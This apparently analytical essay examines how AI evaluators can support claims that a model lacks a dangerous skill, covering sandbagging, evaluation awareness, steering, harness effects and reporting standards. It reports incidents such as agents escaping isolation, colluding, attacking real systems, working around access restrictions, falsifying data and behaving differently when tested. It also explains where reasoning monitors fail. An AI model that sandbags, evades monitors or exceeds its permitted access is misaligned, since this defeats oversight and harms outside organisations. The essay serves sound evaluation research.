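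METR had not verified these statements and said it was assuming they were true. It sent the checklist on 5 November, received answers to the most critical parts on 10 November and gave OpenAI a preliminary report four days later, which left little time for checking.

The assurances are still more useful than a general promise of honesty. Most are about what happened in training or what staff know, so an employee can recognize a false one and say why it is false. Other evaluators can also use them to decide what to investigate.

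To look for sandbagging, METR examined 81 transcripts in which the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was visible. An automated monitor flagged seven, and human reviewers found that all seven were false alarms. In earlier tests, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of reasoning about sandbagging. If this process had a 79% chance of catching a sandbagging model and always cleared an honest one after human review, a clean result would lower a 5% probability of sandbagging to about 1.1%.

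But that calculation applies only to a model that reasons about underperforming where the monitor can read it. If a developer trains the underperformance in directly, the model need not reason about it, and Taylor and colleagues say that monitoring the reasoning can't detect this kind of sandbagging. For M's hiding condition, the clean transcripts would therefore leave the 5% roughly unchanged. They are better evidence on whether M itself decides to fail, but only if training hasn't taught the model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning. OpenAI's second assurance in the table addresses that condition. METR called its evidence weak and wrote that it was not as confident as it would like to be.

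Developers may not always be able to give that assurance. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, discusses Anthropic's August 2026 report partly under a heading about exposing the model's reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Graders who reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning may teach it to write what they like to see.

In June 2026, METR again relied on OpenAI when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The three time horizons for the model were unusable, so METR used the long-term trend in AI and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the published summary. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public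 information.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR has gradually gained access to more of developers' private information. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material. METR still had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and it conceded that its procedure would fail if a developer tried to game the review.

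Access like this can at least make a reviewer harder to satisfy. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. After reading non-public material, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion and criticised the rigor of the analysis. This criticism concerns the quality of the argument and doesn't show that Anthropic hid anything.

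METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR also lists a March 2026 project in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. The following month, METR reported that two outsiders, one from its own staff and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had also found new vulnerabilities.

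These projects are a precedent for embedded evaluators, but they were about whether a company would notice an agent misbehaving. An evaluator who wants to know whether somebody trained M to hide a skill has to look at the training. METR proposed something closer to this after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior. The researchers would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

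Independent checks become more necessary as models behave better on the surface. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's cheating and concealment were so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer such faults, METR might worry more, since training could have taught the model to avoid detection rather than to behave better. METR says nobody can tell which has happened from ordinary pre-deployment tests, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now includes a proposal to examine developers' internal incidents and ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of something worse.

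### What access would settle

If the regulator can only send M instructions and read its replies, people who hold the four positions will advise her differently. Earman and colleagues would have the developer report M's success rate in the simulation and make no claim about what M can't do. Pietroski and Rey's requirement applies to M's critics as well as its developer. A critic who concludes from M's failure that somebody must have rigged it has no more independent evidence than a developer who concludes from M's success that somebody must have helped.

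Lange's approach helps clarify what the condition means. Evaluators can agree that a password lock suppresses a skill, and compare new cases with that one, but they still won't know whether a skill was suppressed in M. A safety engineer would record the condition as an assumption, as METR did with OpenAI's assurances. This seems the most useful of the four approaches while the evidence is missing, as long as nobody mistakes a recorded assumption for a confirmed one.

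With enough access, most of the disagreement would disappear, because all four positions allow a claim to rely on a condition that people have properly checked. The regulator would need permission to train M on demonstrations, the developer's full training records for M, and private interviews with the people who did the work. A developer that trained M in secret could also leave that training out of the records. An auditor could compare the computing time the developer paid for with the time used by the recorded training runs, and the developer would have to explain any large gap. But adding a hidden behavior to an existing model may take so little computing that no gap would be visible, so the regulator would have to rely on the interviews and on what happens when she trains M herself.

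## Whether the absence of outside help can be specified and varied

The claim about M also depends on nobody outside helping it. Testers have much more control over this condition than over the one about hidden training. They can't vary M's training history, but they decide what M gets, so they can give it money in some attempts but not in others and compare the results. However, they can only add or remove kinds of help that someone has named, and "help" covers many things.

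### Six kinds of help

| Kind of support | Example for M | Can testers vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| People | An engineer restarts a crashed copy | Yes, but it takes working hours, and the result depends on who the person is |
| Other models | A stronger model suggests where to rent | Yes, if they can really keep the models apart |
| Tools and software around the model | A notebook that M can reread later | Yes, cheaply, but they can't remove all of it |
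| Computing budget | More reasoning before each action | Yes, in small steps |
| Money and accounts | $500, or an account that has passed an identity check | Yes in a simulation, less easily with real companies |
| Network access | Public web pages | Yes, but the live internet is risky and changes every day |

A test can exclude money, people and other models entirely, but not software or computing power. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so to rent a computer, M needs a harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. M also needs computing power to produce any output. For software and computing power, "without help" therefore has to mean "with this stated amount", which the testers have to choose.

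If each of the six kinds of outside help is either low or high, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and testing each one 20 times would take 1,280 attempts. Testers could save a lot of work by varying one kind at a time and adding up the effects, but this doesn't work when the effect of one kind depends on the level of another, which is sometimes the case.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses conversations that become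 too long (OpenAI calls this condensing "compaction").

On the same games, Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the other. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. ARC Prize repeated the test at six reasoning-effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
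| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one point in the other. The second gain was small partly because a score of 98% has almost no room to rise. Still, how much extra reasoning helps Astra at these games depends on the harness.

OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from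 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI doesn't report how much each setting contributed.

OpenAI looked into this because its staff found the low scores puzzling. Developers hope for low scores on tests of dangerous skills, so they may be less inclined to ask whether the harness lowered the score. An inability claim based on the 13.3% score would have left out most of what Sol could do with two settings OpenAI already used in its own products.

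ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, which let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools. That is fair for a comparison with people, but for an inability claim it seems better to count the environment that runs the programs as outside support and the programs themselves as the model's own work.

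### People with and without a model

People are harder to add and remove than software settings, but researchers have run the reverse experiment, giving models to some people and not to others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one, with 77 people, could also use language models. These came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were switched off. The other 76 people had no access to language models.

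Over eight weeks, the participants worked through laboratory tasks that together simulate how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no human guidance, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

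That interval is consistent with models more than doubling a novice's chance of success and with models greatly reducing it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results suggested a modest benefit. The group with models got further in 21 of 22 steps, and a pooled analysis of all the tasks, added after the researchers saw the results, estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

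The trial also used models from summer 2025. It began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, or the effect of models with better tools.

The trial is a good example of how to define "no outside help" precisely. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging for everyone and let participants read discussion forums but not post on them. When they checked whether participants had followed the rules, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Others may have used AI tools without admitting it. Both groups had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a novice working alone would have to obtain. This was a great deal of help,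 but the comparison was still fair because both groups had it.

The same kind of support can have a very different effect on another task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that on biology problems done at a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy on problems and completion of laboratory work are different measures, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable. Zhang also found that the models often did better alone than with a novice.

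A human helper who is good at managing servers could keep a copy of M running for 30 days while M contributed nothing. If the testers add such a helper, they also need attempts in which she looks after an ordinary program instead of M, so that they can tell whether they have measured M's skill or hers.

### Isolation that wasn't there

Specifying that a kind of help is absent does not ensure that it is. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and restrict their internet access, but both measures failed. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Together they reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, and about 700 joined the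 attack.

OpenAI disclosed the break-out on 21 July. The three investigators then spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Their data lacked a small part of the communication. Because there was so much text, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the tested agents had falsified something, though only on a small scale. A tester would normally use these transcripts to find out whether an agent had received help.

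The disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and got into real systems, belonging to three outside organisations in all. The instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the test environment. Neither company had noticed, and nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

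The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found it in August in a further set of transcripts with internet access, while preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported some milder cases, including Claude working around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token.

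"No internet access" was a definite condition, but it was untested. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs as they happened would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Stating the condition so confidently may have made a check seem unnecessary.

Suppose M's 20 attempts had a similar leak. If a copy received secret help and still failed, its failure is usually stronger evidence that M can't do the task alone, though not if M believed it had no internet access and never looked for any. Contact between the copies is more damaging, because the 14% limit on M's success rate assumes 20 independent attempts. For example, the first copy might tell the others that the task is impossible, and they might all give up. In the extreme case where all 20 attempts succeed or fail together, 20 failures count as one. A single failure has a 5% chance even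 if M's success rate is 95%, so the limit rises from 14% to 95%.

### Internet access left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in its cyber tests, whereas Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the access in Anthropic's own incidents was a mistake. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, which had open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it too. AISI had assumed that the agents would use it to download tools, but in 10 of the runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI has found no resulting harm.

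AISI found out on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour and then reviewed them. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the test.

The runs also show that network access is hard to treat as a single factor. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and other things it had left behind. Agents also tried to trick real people into running or approving harmful code. By switching on the internet, AISI had also made other models, accounts and human help available. If M succeeded only with internet access, testers would still have to find out which of these explained its success.

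A generous test can cover all 64 combinations of support with one set of attempts, provided that extra help never makes M worse. If M gets plenty of all six kinds of support and fails all 20 attempts, its success rate is below 14% with that support and, under that assumption, with any smaller amount. But extra help sometimes does make a model worse. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort, and Zhang's models often did worse with a novice than alone. The testers should therefore also try a few of the smaller combinations.

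AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is building finer network controls into its cyber tests. Both measures should reduce the danger to outsiders, but they also make a test less like the conditions in which an attacker would use the model.

### Who would use M without help?

An inability claim that covers only a model without outside help may not matter much if nearly everyone who uses the model gives it help. M's customers will probably give it a memory, a payment card and someone to restart it when it crashes. Similarly, OpenAI recommends comparing models on ARC-AGI-3 under the settings that best match real use.

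One reply is that a test without help isolates the model's own contribution. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness in roughly this way, arguing that the comparison is fair because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It treats performance with a provider's own features as a separate question, and now plans to publish both results.

A regulator might want to know how much M itself contributes because she can restrict some kinds of help without restricting M. Suppose the testers run four sets of 20 attempts, and copies last 30 days as often as shown below.

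| | No human helper | A helper for one hour a day |
|---|---|---|
| M opens its own accounts | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| M starts with a verified account | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The regulator learns that M is unlikely to manage alone and that stricter control of verified accounts might prevent most of the successes. She would have missed the 14 successes if the testers had only run M without help, and she wouldn't know what to restrict if they had only run it with all the help. She still needs the comparison with an ordinary program, because if the same helper with a verified account kept one running in 13 of 20 attempts, M would have added very little.

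The reply has a weakness, because M's "own contribution" isn't a single quantity. In the table, a verified account adds nothing without a helper and 65 percentage points with one. M's contribution may depend on its surroundings in the same way. The objection therefore seems right about release decisions, which should rest on tests with the help that customers and criminals are likely to give the model. Testing the model without help as well gives a baseline for measuring what each kind of help adds.

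Readers may also forget the condition. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Readers could just as easily shorten "M can't keep a copy running without help" to "M can't keep a copy running".

### A list and a remainder

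The earlier version of M's condition didn't settle what to do about free trials, or about a stranger whom M persuades to pay its rent. A better version lists what M had and then says what the testers left out:

> In 20 attempts in the simulated market, no copy of M ran for 30 days. In each attempt, M had $500 on the first day, version 2 of the test harness with a notebook and a place to run programs, the same fixed computing budget, and a saved copy of public web pages. It had no live internet access, no accounts except those it opened itself, and no contact with real people, other models or the other 19 attempts, though the simulation included scripted sellers and strangers. We count anything M buys, takes, persuades someone to give it or gets through an offer open to every customer as M's own doing. The claim does not cover M with any other support. We did not test M with a human helper,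 a verified account, another model or live internet access, and there may be kinds of help we have not thought of.

The testers can change any item on the list and run the attempts again. Earman and colleagues would probably accept this part, since it states what M had and doesn't rely on the word "help". The last two sentences are partly open-ended, but a regulator can see from them where the evidence stops. If a copy later survives in the real market with live internet access, the developer can fairly say that the claim didn't cover that case, but it can't say that it had evidence this wouldn't happen.

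When a new kind of help appears, such as a free advice line for anyone with a broken server, evaluators can compare it with the items on the list, as Lange suggests, and add their decision about whether it counts as outside help.

The testers can also check whether the list was true. Before the real attempts, colleagues could secretly plant ten messages or small payments where M's copies would find them, and see how many the testers notice. If the testers notice nine, they would probably notice most real leaks of the same kind, though perhaps not other kinds. After another 20 attempts with a verified account, the testers could move that item from the remainder to the list. They can't do this with a kind of help nobody has thought of, but other people's accidents can suggest some. For example, anyone who has read AISI's report can check whether earlier attempts left accounts that later ones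 could use.

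## Whether a test can disturb the condition it relies on

Testers can give M a verified account in some attempts, withhold it in others and compare the results. But every attempt is a test, so if M recognises tests and chooses to fail them, all the results will come from attempts in which M hides what it can do. M could sandbag in this way even if the developer is honest, because it could work out for itself that a high score might delay its release or lead to retraining.

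The claim that M lacks the skill therefore assumes that M tries as hard in the simulation as it would in use. Philosophers have run into a similar problem with much simpler things, such as wires and drinking glasses.

### A wire that goes dead when touched

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. A fragile glass, for example, tends to break when something strikes it. The obvious analysis is that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response on receiving the stimulus. *Minkish dispositions* quotes an objection from the philosopher C. B. Martin, who imagined a machine called an electro-fink connected to a dead wire. When a conductor touches the wire, the machine detects the contact and instantly makes the wire live until the contact ends. So current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead.

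The machine can also run in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead as soon as anything touches it. An electrician who checks the wire by touching it with a meter will find it dead every time. Schrenk (2010) explains in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* that the two cases together show that "current would flow if a conductor touched it" is neither necessary nor sufficient for a wire to be live.

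Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, accepted Martin's refutation and tried to repair the analysis. In one of his examples, a sorcerer is fond of a glass that is exactly like the others from the same production line. If anything strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that stops it from being fragile. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but Lewis says it is fragile now, because it is the same inside as the other glasses, which are fragile.

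Lewis's repair, slightly simplified, is that a glass is fragile if it has some internal property B such that, if something struck the glass and the glass kept B for long enough, the blow and B would together make it break. The sorcerer's spell would remove B, so Lewis considers what would happen if B stayed. He holds only B fixed. If everything inside the glass had to stay the same, the glass couldn't bend or vibrate, so it wouldn't break.

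A mask blocks the response without removing the disposition. For example, a poison swallowed with its antidote is still poisonous, but nobody dies. Holding B fixed doesn't help, because the poison never loses B. Lewis replies that the stimulus needs a better description, such as "swallowed without its antidote", and suspects that any remaining disagreement is a matter of book-keeping. According to Gundersen's *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited* (2017), the philosophers Alexander Bird and Choi argue that masks remain counterexamples to Lewis's analysis.

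Lewis's reply seems good enough for poisons with known antidotes. If nobody can say what would count as an antidote, the reply leads back to Lange's dilemma. Lewis also reports Martin's warning that adding "ceteris paribus" to the simple analysis won't help. The object's dispositions are among the things that would have to stay equal, so the analysis would be circular. A safety case is circular in the same way if it says that M would show the skill in a test, other things being equal, and the "other things" include M's tendency to show its skills.

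Deliberate failure by M is more like a mask than a fink, because an ordinary test doesn't change M's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A skill stored in them is still there after the test. Training M on a correct demonstration is more like Martin's original machine, because it may create the skill it was supposed to reveal.

### What it means for a model to try

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin define a capability, roughly, as something a model would reliably succeed at if it tried. A failure then counts against the capability only if the model was trying.

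They don't assume that a model has a will. A model "tries" to do a task, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They suggest a test with two parts:

- If someone changes a detail that matters to the task, the output should change.
- If someone changes a detail that doesn't matter, the output should stay the same.

Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, it should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24 and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model told to answer 57 to everything would fail the first part of the test, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

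An evaluator following Harding and Sharadin's method runs the model on many questions in several settings, discards the outputs where it wasn't trying, and looks at the rest. The model has the capability if, in some setting, it reliably succeeds when it tries. The evaluator has to decide in advance how to tell whether the model was trying, so she can't simply discard the results she dislikes. If she discards most of the outputs, Harding and Sharadin think she should be wary of drawing conclusions from the few that remain.

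Suppose M rents the same expensive server in 15 of its 20 attempts, even though the testers offer an identical one at a quarter of the price. A model trying to make $500 last would probably switch. If the evaluator discards those 15 attempts, she has five failures left, and the 95% upper limit on M's success rate when it tries rises from 14% to 45%.

A model that sandbags carefully could pass this test. A student who wants to fail a maths exam without arousing suspicion will give different wrong answers to different questions, and repeat the same wrong answer when a question is reworded. Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators can't determine from behavior alone what best explains an output, and may have to look inside the model.

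Harding and Sharadin also discuss a model trained so effectively that it never tries to produce hate speech, whatever anyone asks. It might succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say that it can. They are unsure whether the conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" is even true or false here, and mention a possible amendment requiring that some action available to the model would lead to success. For a safety case, it matters more whether someone could make the model try again. They note that if a little further training brings out a skill, this is indirect evidence that the model already had it.

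In their account, a content filter works like the antidote to the poison. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful answer, the model and filter together can't produce one, but the model keeps a "masked" ability to produce one. A thief who copied the model without the filter would get that ability.

### How often models say they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes an early case in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, during an exercise in finding information, spontaneously reasoned that it was being tested. Other researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognise tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and often understood their purpose. In 2025, Needham and colleagues systematically studied how models tell tests from real use.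 More recently, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures from two sources. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past conversations and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn, while another model imitated the software tools' responses. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested Astra for deception and sabotage. Both organisations looked for signs of awareness in the models' written reasoning.

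| Setting | Model | Runs that showed awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original employee conversations | Several models | 0.76% |
| Replayed employee tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed employee tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, extra-high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

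In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and because awareness of being tested was so common, it concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

OpenAI had a similar problem when it planted a tempting but forbidden shortcut in very difficult hacking tasks. At maximum effort, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, objects that Astra reasoned about how OpenAI would grade it in at least half of its runs. The objection has merit because OpenAI says that such results can be treated like those of a test the model saw in training. But Astra seems to have reasoned mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is different from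 recognising the trap.

Awareness of being tested could make a model behave worse, although people often assume it makes a model behave better. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges with apparent internet access, and in some runs Astra attacked software outside the challenge. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted against real targets. A model's mistaken belief that it is in a test can therefore be dangerous in itself.

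These percentages count only awareness that a model puts into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what models represent internally about being tested from what they say or do about it. All the models it examined represented tests and real use differently, at least at some stages of processing, though a model may represent this difference without acting on it.

Most of the figures also come from tests of whether a model misbehaves rather than tests of what it can do. A model that recognises an alignment test and behaves well might not fail a skills test on purpose. The figures show that models often have the awareness they would need to fail deliberately, but not how often they do so.

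### Making a model less aware

The simplest way to look for an effect of awareness is to compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehavior flags than Sol on the replayed tasks, and 57% fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness. Astra's advantage persisted, which is reassuring, but unspoken awareness could still have affected the remaining runs. The excluded tasks may also have differed in other ways, such as by being harder or more artificial.

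An intervention avoids the second problem, because researchers can keep the task the same and change the model's awareness. One method is steering. A model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers. Researchers record these numbers while the model reads material that looks like a test, and again while it reads material that looks like real use. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. As the model works, they replace its internal state h with

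h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. If the model then behaves differently on the same task, the change in its internal state caused the difference.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment of this kind, in which Anthropic suppressed directions associated with awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and pretending to be aligned. The model became more willing to cooperate with human misuse and harmful instructions, but its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with this steering, it misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it.

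Some of the model's good behavior in misuse tests may have depended on recognising that it was being tested. But a steering direction meant to capture this awareness may also capture something else, such as general caution. Suppressing caution would make a model more willing to help with misuse even if its beliefs about being tested stayed the same. The summary also describes a plot of six steering conditions, in which conditions with more awareness generally had more misaligned behavior. One would expect the opposite if awareness alone were restraining the model.

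Steering M would be more informative if it revealed the skill than if it didn't. Suppose the testers run 20 attempts while suppressing M's awareness and another 20 while subtracting a random direction of the same size. Six copies last 30 days in the first group and none in the second. If the choice of direction made no difference, all six successes would fall in the first group only about 1% of the time. Subtracting a direction is also unlikely to teach M how to manage servers, so M very probably had the skill already. A critic would then have the independent evidence that Pietroski and Rey require for claiming that something other than inability explained M's earlier failures.

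If all 40 copies fail, M may lack the skill, the steering may have been too weak to remove M's awareness, or the steering may have been so strong that M could no longer do anything difficult. The testers can check for the last possibility by giving the steered model ordinary server tasks that M normally completes.

Checking that the awareness has gone is harder. The steering may only make M less likely to mention tests, while M still recognises them. A probe that reads the same direction v is no better as a check, because subtracting v automatically lowers its reading. The testers need a separate measure, such as whether M can still sort transcripts into tests and real use when asked.

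Despite these gaps, steering seems to provide the strongest available evidence on this condition, because M is much more likely to succeed under steering if it was hiding the skill than if it lacks it. Logs of ordinary attempts can look the same in both cases.

### Watching the model at work

Another approach is to monitor the model outside tests. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring for misaligned behavior on all of Astra's external use that involves tools. Monitoring is more likely to catch a model that chooses to fail tests than one whose hidden skill needs a password, because the first might use the skill once it believes the testing is over.

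Customers probably won't ask M to keep a copy of itself running, but they may ask for help with servers. Suppose M completes 30% of server tasks in tests and 50% of similar tasks for customers. M may have held back in the tests, or customers may have given it better tools or more help. To separate these explanations, the developer could replay the customers' tasks with the same tools and help, as OpenAI did with its employees' tasks. A perfect replay would remove the problem, because a model can't respond to a difference it can't detect.

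OpenAI's replays were close to the originals but not perfect. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the original from two transcripts, it wrongly chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. This is some evidence that the replays were realistic, but Astra may detect cues that Sol misses.

A model may also believe it is being tested when it is in real use. Some models showed signs of believing this in the original employee conversations, which were not tests. If M suspects a test in both settings, it may behave the same way in both, but only while the suspicion lasts.

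A monitor also needs to distinguish deliberate failure from inability. OpenAI says this is difficult to do conclusively from a model's actions alone, and that written reasoning can help. But Astra tends to write less reasoning than Sol, and what it writes often contains less of the evidence a monitor needs.

Monitoring produces evidence only after people have started using the model, which may be too late for a skill that could do great harm. A developer can reduce the risk by starting with a small group of users. OpenAI, for example, restricted Astra's internal use for an initial period before making it more widely available to staff. But an inability claim that supports this first step can't rely on monitoring that hasn't happened yet, so the developer still needs evidence from tests that M may recognise.

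## How evaluation reports should state their conditions

A regulator deciding whether to allow M's release will probably learn about the tests from a written report. M may have recognised the tests, or its developer may have trained it to fail them, so the regulator needs to know what the evaluators assumed and how well they checked those assumptions. Existing rules and standards require some of this information.

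### What rules and standards require

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) promise to write a Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report must explain why the model's large-scale risks are acceptable. Measure 7.2 also requires it to describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which this justification "would no longer hold". According to the Commission's page about the code, the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

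Measure 7.2 comes close to requiring a list of background conditions. If M's developer argues that M is safe to release because it can't keep a copy of itself running, the developer should mention that lower rents or a verified account could undermine the argument. But the measure works better for future events than for conditions that were false from the start. For example, a developer may leave out hidden training because it seems too far-fetched to mention or because the developer wants to conceal it. The measure also doesn't require the developer to explain how it checked a condition.

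Other parts of the chapter fill some of these gaps. Companies must explain their assumptions about how people will use the model, and must test it with methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging. They must also describe the limitations of their safety measures. For example, the chapter notes that training on examples of bad behavior can make later bad behavior harder to identify. A company must update its report if one of the listed conditions comes about, if the model gets new tools, or if there is other good reason to think that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. The last of these would cover a condition that had been false all along.

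*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological skills. One criterion is that a report state what evidence could have "falsified" its conclusion. If it concludes from low scores that a model was below a danger threshold, it must say what results would have shown that the model was above the threshold. For full credit, it must also say whether this interpretation was registered beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. In an invented example, a developer tells British and American government institutes before testing that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five warning signs appear. One sign is that the model improves novices' performance by 30 percentage points or more.

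For M, this criterion is too easy to meet, because the developer could write that ten long-lived copies out of 20 would have falsified its conclusion. That is true, but a model that was hiding the skill would never have produced that result. The developer also needs to say what would falsify the assumption that M wasn't hiding the skill, and none of the 28 criteria directly covers hidden training or a model's recognition of tests.

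Another STREAM criterion is more helpful on outside support. It requires authors to report results under different test conditions, such as other tools or safeguards, or to say that they didn't try any. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary model that scores 47.3% in the standard test and 52.6% with extra software around it. The model scores 63.7% when it also has more computing resources and only its best run out of five is counted.

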